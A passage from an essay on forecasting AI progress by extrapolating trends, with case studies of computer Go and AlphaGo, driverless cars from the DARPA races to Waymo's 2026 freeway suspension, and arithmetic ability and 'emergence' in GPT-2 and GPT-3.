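Handicap games show the same pause. Lee and colleagues put the best programs at about four stones behind top professionals from 2012 to 2015. In March 2015 the former champion Cho Chikun lost to one program that had four stones and beat another that had three, according to results that CWI, a Dutch research institute, keeps online. A leaflet from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) still rated programs at only amateur 5 or 6 dan. (The British Go Association mentions a three-stone win over a top professional in June 2013, but computer-go.info lists that opponent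 only as 9 dan on an internet server.)

One forum member had found it hard to imagine Monte Carlo search reaching professional strength, because professionals sometimes play a move whose value appears only 21 moves later. Another had thought further progress depended on a new breakthrough. Like Teytaud's remarks about unfinished fights, this was specific evidence of a ceiling, which is more than citing the first-step fallacy alone provides.

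Extended to the end of 2015, the 2009–2012 trend line reached 9 dan, but Zen was still more than three ranks below that. Yamashita's date was nearly right, although the method that had produced the trend did not reach that rank. A projection redone in early 2015 would have given a date of about 2020, and one based only on the previous three years would have given no date.

The next method was already visible in December 2014, when two teams, one of them at DeepMind, trained neural networks to predict the moves of strong players. DeepMind's network predicted 55% of them correctly, and the other team's predicted 41–44%. In *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*, an article on deep learning in computer Go, Ito calls such results early signs of what followed, though he adds that AlphaGo exceeded researchers' expectations. Someone following only the ranks of finished programs would have missed these signs, because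 the networks had not yet changed the ranks much.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with networks that DeepMind trained in three stages. In the first, a policy network learned to predict the next move from about 160,000 KGS games by strong players, which contained some 30 million positions. This took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In the second, DeepMind spent a day improving a copy of the network by having it play games and adjusting it towards moves that led to wins.

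DeepMind used the improved copy to generate another 30 million positions, not to play matches. It then trained a value network on those positions for a week to estimate who would win from a given position. This network was the scoring formula that Go programmers had lacked. As Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes, the policy network narrows the search to promising moves during a game, so the program wastes few playouts on bad ones. The value network evaluates the positions the search reaches, and AlphaGo combines that evaluation with the results of playouts.

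In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the match. DeepMind also tested a single-machine version with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, which won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it still beat Crazy Stone 77% of the time and Zen 86%.

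Four stones are worth 3.5 ranks, which is 2.7 years of progress at Zen's rate in 2009–2012 or seven years at the slower rate since Handtalk. The gain looks smaller when measured against people. DeepMind's Elo ratings put the single-machine version of AlphaGo at 2,890, almost level with Fan at 2,908. Fan's professional 2-dan rank converts to 6⅔ dan, only about one rank above Zen. The jump was therefore between one rank and more than three, depending on whether the opponents were people or programs.

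### Do the inputs explain the jump?

Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Brundage disagreed in the February 2016 post. He accepted that AlphaGo was impressive, but argued that people should be somewhat less surprised given its hardware, data and team size.

Brundage's best evidence is hardware. The weakest AlphaGo that DeepMind tested had one GPU and a rating of about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated well over 3,000. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. He also noted that AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games and that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two building a rival program called darkforest. The usual comparison therefore put AlphaGo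 against a much smaller project with far less hardware.

The ratings partly support this. With 8 GPUs, AlphaGo was about as strong as Fan. The version that played the match was rated 3,140, which implies it would win about four in five games against him. Without the extra hardware, the match would probably have been even instead of 5–0.

More hardware does not explain why AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs. Going from 1 GPU to 8 added about 700 Elo points, while going from 8 to 176 added only 250, so most of the gain came within a single machine. The largest version of Facebook's program had 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, though fewer CPUs, and it reached only 5 dan on KGS. AlphaGo also beat every existing program without any tree search, as Brundage himself notes. That result is hard to attribute to a bigger search on bigger machines.

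Hardware mattered most in training, which Brundage says little about. Lee and colleagues estimate that to reproduce AlphaGo, a team with four GPUs would have needed 362.5 days to train the networks and another 2,411 days to generate positions for the value network, assuming this required 600 billion moves at 720 moves a second per GPU. The total is more than seven and a half years, even if every setting was right the first time. A small team with the same idea in 2014 could therefore have been unable to carry it out.

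Zen's later progress partly tests what the method could do on ordinary machines. The version that reached 7 dan in January 2016 had begun to use neural networks and ran on one 24-core server. Its developers then added a value network, and another forum thread, *Zen19K 8d*, records a rise to 8 dan, again in fast games. In June it beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, Uberdude calls this a first for a commercially available program. That November it played three even games against Cho Chikun and won one. According to notes from the University of Alberta, it ran on a single $15,000 computer.

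Within about a year of AlphaGo's match with Fan, Zen, a much smaller project running on one machine, took a game from a former champion. This suggests that AlphaGo's strength came more from its new method than from the size of its cluster. However, Zen's team had DeepMind's published paper to work from, and might have taken much longer to find the value network on its own.

The argument about data has held up less well. Brundage wrote that learning without human games would be more impressive, and that until DeepMind did this, nobody could tell how much of AlphaGo's strength came from those games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and became stronger than the original in 40 days. Human games may have made the first version quicker to build, but the method did not need them.

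The effect of team size is harder to test. Brundage cites Alex Champandard's account of a meeting around early 2015 where specialists in game AI agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Darkforest gained two or three ranks in a few months with hardly any staff. Together these make it plausible that Go programs would have reached professional strength within a few years without DeepMind. Brundage thinks AlphaGo may have been early by about that much.

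Counting the inputs helps separate better methods from greater spending, but the level reached in 2015 was real either way. Predicting when a computer would beat Lee Sedol meant forecasting the spending as well. Forecasters could not read that spending from the time trend of public programs, because no large company had put a large team on the problem until 2014. They could have given two dates, one for continued work by small teams and one for a major effort, which is close to what Brundage recommends.

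Brundage also extrapolated a scaling trend before the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's ratings with different numbers of GPUs at two seconds a move. Brundage extended the trend to the equivalent of five minutes a move, closer to match conditions, and got a rating of about 3,500, similar to Lee's. He warned that the returns to hardware might shrink at higher levels, but because DeepMind was also improving the program, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. It is unclear from the match how much of AlphaGo's strength came from extra thinking time, since DeepMind had spent the five months since October improving everything else.

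## Driverless cars, 2004–2026

Driverless cars improved greatly between 2004 and 2026, but several of the companies building them forecast their arrival years too early. The failures that matter in driving are rare. American drivers average about half a million miles between reported crashes, so a car can drive well all day and still be far more dangerous than a person. A Go program, by contrast, can lose thousands of practice games without harming anyone, and its rank describes how well it usually plays.

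### The DARPA races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its first race for driverless vehicles on 13 March 2004. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and DARPA (2006) later told Congress that the best one travelled about 7 miles, or 5% of the course. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) describes how a Hummer lost its sensors, veered off course and got stuck on a rock, where rubber torn from its spinning tyres caught fire. A DARPA manager still called the performances "extremely impressive" and noted that the course became much harder after the first five miles.

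On 8 October 2005 five vehicles finished a new 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car won, averaging 19.1 miles an hour. Twenty-one of the 23 starters went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

An observer could have predicted this. In May 2005 DARPA staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle drive a standard 200-metre course three times. The results correlated well with performance in the race. At the qualifying event just before the race, the first vehicle to attempt the test course completed it.

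The third race, on 3 November 2007, added traffic. On a former air force base in Victorville, California, the cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying the state's traffic rules. They had to park, merge and take turns at junctions, among other robots and dozens of cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won. Two of the finishers, from MIT and Cornell, had collided with each other at low speed during the race.

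All three races were held under protected conditions. In 2005 DARPA closed the area around the route, started the vehicles five minutes apart and followed each one with a crew that could stop it by remote control. The 2007 course had no pedestrians or working traffic lights. The races were good evidence that cars could follow a route and avoid obstacles for several hours, but they could not show how often a car would fail in a year on public roads.

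### What companies forecast

Google started its driverless-car project in 2009 with leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2017 the project, by then a separate company called Waymo, was carrying selected residents around the Phoenix suburbs, usually with an employee at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted.

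In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. At the end of 2021, Ford cars with self-driving software from Argo AI were carrying passengers in Miami, but with safety staff on board. Ford stopped funding Argo in 2022 and never launched the promised car.

General Motors told investors in November 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would start a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Cruise postponed the launch in the summer of 2019 and first gave the public driverless rides in 2022, in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

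Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described Tesla as testing driverless vehicles.

These forecasts are an imperfect test of extrapolation, because companies that need investors and engineers have reasons to name early dates. But none of the four announcements specified what failure rate the cars would have to reach or how quickly they were approaching it.

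### How many miles show that a car is safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low failure rate. They started from the record of human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

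Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the test would require 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

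That would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. To show that they are better, a tester has to compare their rate, λ, with the human rate, H:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers do, n is about 11 billion miles.

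| What the test has to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries | Miles needed, reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Larger improvements would take fewer miles to demonstrate, about 1.1 billion for cars that halved the death rate.

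The winner of the 2005 race drove 132 miles, about one four-thousandth of the average distance between reported crashes by human drivers. The best distance had grown from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, a car would have driven 275 million miles without failing by 2013. But the trend had only two points, from different courses, and the finish line limited the second. It also measured how far a car could get before it broke down or left the route, not how far it could drive without killing someone.

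Rare failures also make slopes hard to measure. As cars improve, their failures become rarer, so an observer needs more miles to detect each further improvement. By the time a fleet has driven those miles, its software has usually changed.

### California's disengagement reports

California required companies testing driverless cars on its public roads to report each year how far they drove and how often the automatic mode disengaged. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over. Disengagements are more common than crashes, so they seemed to offer a faster measure.

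Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,200 miles. For 2020, Waymo reported one every 30,000 miles. The distance between disengagements had doubled about every 13 months, and at that rate it would have reached half a million miles, the human average between reported crashes, by early 2025. But in 2021, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco, the distance fell to about 8,000 miles.

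The car had probably not become four times worse in a year. Busy city streets produce more takeovers than quiet suburban ones, and the reports did not adjust for the difference. Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

A disengagement does not necessarily mean that the driver prevented a crash. Google simulated the 69 cases in its first report where drivers had taken over for safety, and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. A low count also did not rule out serious failures. Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement for 2022, far more than Waymo, and lost its permits in October 2023.

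### Waymo's record

Waymo passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026, it counted 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. They had called it impossible to drive that far before offering the cars to the public. Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after opening its service, an approach somewhat like the pilot studies they recommended.

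This is enough driving for a firm comparison of injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were down 95%, with about 3 instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. The benchmark uses police records from the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. For the injury comparison, Waymo also raises it to account for unreported crashes.

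*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

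The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. This weakens the injury comparison more than the crash comparison. The study also did not cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

Waymo's level of safety on city streets is good, but its safety relative to human drivers has shown little slope. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the same figure in June 2026 after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Because these are running totals, the miles added between the two reports must have been about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the first 170 million. Waymo added Atlanta during this period, so its cars could have improved somewhat on the streets it already served without changing the overall figure.

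Waymo's passenger numbers have a steeper trend. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. The arithmetic was right, since rides had been doubling every five months. But growth then slowed, and in November 2026 *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) put weekly rides at just over half a million. They had taken about 19 months to double once. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about 3.5 million.

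### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) places the closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

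Waymo had already had time to fix the problem, since similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, calls this the year's second halt to freeway rides in California. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that the company had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, says the cars still struggle with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

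Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. They would not have counted in its injury-crash comparison, which excludes freeways anyway. The 82% reduction and the regulator's finding are compatible because they concern different roads and failures.

### A rate without a distance

Second Thoughts' 2023 blog post *The AI Progress Paradox* uses driving as its example of a problem whose difficulties emerge gradually, because engineers discover each set only after solving the previous one. A car that cannot stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and a car that cannot cope with rubbish never covers enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Few people foresaw that pranksters would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a Cruise car would drive into wet concrete.

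A later post, Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, applies this to AI in general and compares it to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. To work out when they will land, the passengers must divide the remaining distance by the boat's speed, and a trend line supplies only the speed. If forecasters keep discovering more distance as AI advances, their predicted dates will keep slipping even when they have measured the speed correctly.

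Driving fits this argument only in part, because some of the gap between early driverless cars and human drivers was always visible. The government published the human death rate every year, and in 2005 anyone could have compared a 132-mile race with the roughly 70 million miles that Americans then drove per death. The failures of November 2026 were not surprises either, since the 2023 post had listed construction and police directing traffic among the things a car must handle. Waymo knew about these obstacles and still had not overcome them on freeways three years later, so the forecasts were wrong partly because progress on known problems was slow.

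An unknown distance can also turn out to be short, as it did with Go, which some people expected to take until 2035. Second Thoughts accepts that particular tasks may fall unexpectedly early. The argument therefore justifies a wider range of dates, but later dates only where there is reason to expect hidden obstacles. Driving gives such a reason, because other people can do almost anything on public roads, whereas the rules of Go fix every situation a program can meet. Programming is closer to driving than to Go, because coding tests leave out much of what makes a program useful at work.

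Defenders of the optimists can reply that driverless cars did arrive, though late. In 2023 Second Thoughts described self-driving cars as "still not ready for prime time". Waymo was then giving about 10,000 rides a week, and three years later it was giving more than 50 times as many. Anyone who inferred from the missed dates that the cars would never arrive made a worse mistake than Brin, whose prediction was off by three years.

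The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. A city planning its roads for the next 30 years would have lost little by expecting driverless taxis in 2017 instead of 2020. But Ford and General Motors spent billions of dollars and gave up before their own services had succeeded. Driverless cars are also more limited than some people promised. Waymo's cars drive without supervision only in certain places and conditions, and IIHS notes that no car can yet do so everywhere.

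## Arithmetic in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Arithmetic is much easier to test than driving, because a computer can generate thousands of sums and mark the answers at once. It became a well-known test of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Both were trained only to predict the next piece of text, and nobody had set out to teach them to add. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had much the same design with 175 billion. A model can write plausible prose by imitating common phrases, but there are a million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000, and few of them appear in any text. A model that answers most of them correctly has probably learned some general method.

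### The GPT-3 experiment

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of the same design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. The researchers wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. Eight tested addition or subtraction with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two tested two-digit multiplication and problems that combine three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly right.

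In the main version, called few-shot, each prompt contained 50 solved examples before the question. The examples did not change the model's parameters and were simply part of the text it had to continue. Brown and colleagues also ran the tests with one example and with none. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) sets the largest model's scores with and without examples side by side:

| Digits | Addition, no examples | Addition, 50 examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, 50 examples |
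|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% |

With examples, GPT-3 also solved 29.2% of the multiplication problems and 21.3% of those with three single digits.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often forgot to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was calculating. But a model that had memorised only the sums of single digits, and applied them column by column, would make the same mistake. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' accuracy on arithmetic correlates closely with how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 had evidently learned more than a list of answers,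 but its method worked better for some numbers than for others.

### From 13 billion to 175 billion parameters

The eight models form a scaling trend. The table shows their few-shot scores on two of the arithmetic tests and on an unrelated test of restoring words spelled backwards.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
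| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0.17% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.24% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.30% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.42% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 0.44% |

The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit sums and less than a tenth of the three-digit sums. GPT-3, about 13 times as large, solved all of the two-digit sums and four-fifths of the three-digit sums.

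Extrapolating from the six smallest models badly underestimates GPT-3. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of their scores against the logarithm of model size predicts that GPT-3 would solve 36% of two-digit sums and 4% of three-digit sums. Adding the 13-billion-parameter model raises the predictions to 74% and 16%, which are still far too low. The projections used a sensible scale and models of a single design, but still failed because the slope became steeper.

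The results on reversed words show why it would have been unwise simply to expect a jump. At 6.7 billion parameters, the models scored near zero on both three-digit addition and reversed words, and both scores had been rising slowly. Addition then rose to 80%, while reversed words stayed below 0.5%. Brown and colleagues report fairly smooth improvement on most of their tasks, and the average over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, but that average did not show which tasks would improve sharply.

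### What people tested on GPT-2

The smaller models in this experiment were separate from GPT-2. The one with 1.3 billion parameters was close to GPT-2 in size, but OpenAI trained it on different text, so its 4.5% on two-digit addition is only a rough guide to what GPT-2 would have scored.

Early tests of GPT-2 were informal. In December 2019, two computational linguists had a version with 774 million parameters complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. The linguists concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, which also learned from text alone, contradicted this prediction less than six months later by solving every two-digit sum in its few-shot test. According to Scene Wiki's index page *GPT-2*, the blog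 Astral Codex Ten also recalled that in 2020 GPT-2 failed to add 2 and 1.

*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a GPT-2 model with extra training on arithmetic problems in which each number is broken into its digits. Calculon did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, where GPT-3 had done poorly, though multiplication remained difficult. This shows that GPT-2's failures were poor evidence of what a model of its size could learn. It doesn't show that the original GPT-2 could already add, because extra training can teach a skill as well as reveal one.

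### The dispute of 2020

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded within days of the GPT-3 results. The post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". In the comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist accepted that the model's general accuracy at predicting text had improved smoothly with size, as earlier work had led people to expect. But the few-shot scores on particular tasks varied enormously. Some had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, and arithmetic, a very basic ability, appeared only in very large models and "noisily even there". Nostalgebraist therefore saw no clear trend towards much better few-shot performance in still larger models. For practical work, a few days spent preparing training examples for the exact task usually gave better results.

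Nostalgebraist, who was not a sceptic about language models, complained partly that the tests underestimated the small models, which could do things in ordinary use that they failed to do in what the blogger called a contrived experimental setting.

Other commenters read the same graphs differently. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would have more impressive and general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. Another commenter argued that this kind of network is not naturally suited to arithmetic, so the appearance of arithmetic ability at any size was strong evidence that the models could generalise.

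Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case for scale at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen had expected the benefits of size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that GPT-3 showed no sign of this. The essay suggests why arithmetic might appear suddenly. A small network can store many separate sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. As the network trains on more text, there are too many sums to store, and the general method takes less space than storing them all. Branwen thought GPT-2 had been too small, or had trained for too little time, to learn comparable methods. The essay proposes this explanation without claiming that anyone had observed the process inside GPT-3.

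In June 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander set out both views in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* and said he didn't know enough to settle the disagreement. The evidence on arithmetic favoured Branwen's view, because the latest part of the curve was also the steepest. Nostalgebraist was right that few-shot results were uneven, with the reversed words a clear example, so improvement on one task was not a reason to expect improvement on every other.

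Others judged GPT-3 by its level alone. *Imitating Imitation* criticises a 2020 article that called any reading of GPT-3 as the beginning of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". The article's mathematics test used numbers with more than four digits, which GPT-3 already handled badly, so it would have missed the improvement on shorter sums. Still, concluding from success on those sums that GPT-3 was on the way to general intelligence would have been the first-step fallacy.

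The argument produced few predictions that anyone could later test against the arithmetic of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One commenter complained that nostalgebraist had made no concrete predictions about how abilities would grow. Branwen asked "How do we predict what emerges when?" but did not answer. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not have placed its scores on the 2020 trend.

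nostalgebraist also thought GPT-3's remaining gap to specially trained models was unlikely to close on Word in Context, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A commenter later pointed out that someone had closed half of the gap just by writing better prompts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance with one example, whereas GPT-3 had not. Brown and colleagues had suggested that the task might need a different kind of network, but PaLM did not use one. Neither result closed the gap completely, but both show that performance on the task could still improve after 2020.

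### How number tokens and missing working lowered scores

GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which are common fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and its tokenizer splits numbers inconsistently rather than digit by digit. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist found that GPT's tokenizer splits 3500 into 35 and 00 but 4500 into 4 and 500. About 96% of four-digit numbers become two tokens, 2% stay whole, and the rest become three, such as 4761, which becomes 4, 76 and 1. To add 3500 and 4500, a model must therefore learn which parts of each token line up. Branwen also blamed tokens for some of GPT-3's poor arithmetic.

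*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) tested models trained on the same sums written in different ways. A model could not learn five-digit addition when numbers were split into fragments. When each digit came with a marker for its position, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2", the model learned to add and subtract accurately with up to 60 digits.

Addition is also hard for a language model because it writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. In 4567 + 5433 = 10000, the model gets the first digit right only if it has already worked out a carry that starts in the last column. Brown and colleagues required the answer immediately, without intermediate steps. A scratchpad gives the model space to write those steps, which spreads the calculation over many tokens. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training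 with scratchpads improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters, less than a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3 model.

GPT-3's scores also depended heavily on format. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) tested the largest version of GPT-3 on addition. The model scored 2% before any extra training. After training on 1,000 examples, it scored between 34% and 99.5%, depending on how the examples set out the answer. Writing the digits in reverse order and using a simplified scratchpad both helped.

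Prompting a model to use a scratchpad, without further training, does not always help. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested this on a later GPT-3 model, with 100 sums of each length and three worked examples in the prompt. In the question format from the original experiment, the model did no better with a scratchpad than without one. When they put commas between the digits, the model failed completely with ordinary examples, and a scratchpad helped a great deal, especially one that spelled out every carry. Even then, the model did worse than it had in the original format without a scratchpad. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a prompt with no examples did not help.

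A low score in 2020 therefore partly reflected how the model was prompted. The clearest evidence is in Brown and colleagues' table, where including 50 examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on five-digit addition from 0.65% to 9.3% without any change to the model. But the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on two-digit sums with more examples, solving 73% with one example and 55.5% with 50. Experiments that retrain a model on sums instead test what its design can learn.

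### Emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They say nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. They report that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 models at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. On a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters.

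The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model performed near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters did better. They suggest that better training data or design changes, such as splitting numbers into single digits, may explain the difference.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. An answer of L tokens is then completely right with probability

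score = p^L

If each digit is a token and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. When p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score climbs from 3% to 59%. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than 5 percentage points, and the step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. Steady improvement per digit therefore appears as a long flat stretch and then a steep rise on a graph of whole answers.

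Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. They kept the models' outputs but changed the measure to token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or remove to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems, because a test with 100 sums can't reliably detect a success rate of 0.1%. On the larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

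Schaeffer and colleagues then looked beyond arithmetic. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice marking, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about exact match but thought it incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked the LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gives to the correct option, and the jumps disappeared.

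### What the change of measure leaves unexplained

The formula is a simplification because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors in different tokens are not really independent. If answers to three-digit sums had three independent digits, GPT-3's score of 80.4% would mean that it got each digit right 93% of the time. At that rate it should have solved about 70% of five-digit sums, but it solved 9.3%. Each digit is evidently harder to get right in longer sums, perhaps because of carries and the awkward way numbers are split into tokens.

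The same calculation, applied to the three-digit scores at each model size, implies that the chance of getting a digit right rose from 11% at 125 million parameters to 21% at 6.7 billion, a 54-fold increase in size. It then reached 44% at 13 billion, only twice the size, and 93% at 175 billion. Marking by the digit makes the rise much less abrupt, but a sharp bend remains. The lowest figures are rough, since 0.15% is three correct answers out of 2,000. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen this bend clearly, because OpenAI gave the public access to only four sizes, none of them between 6.7 billion and 175 billion.

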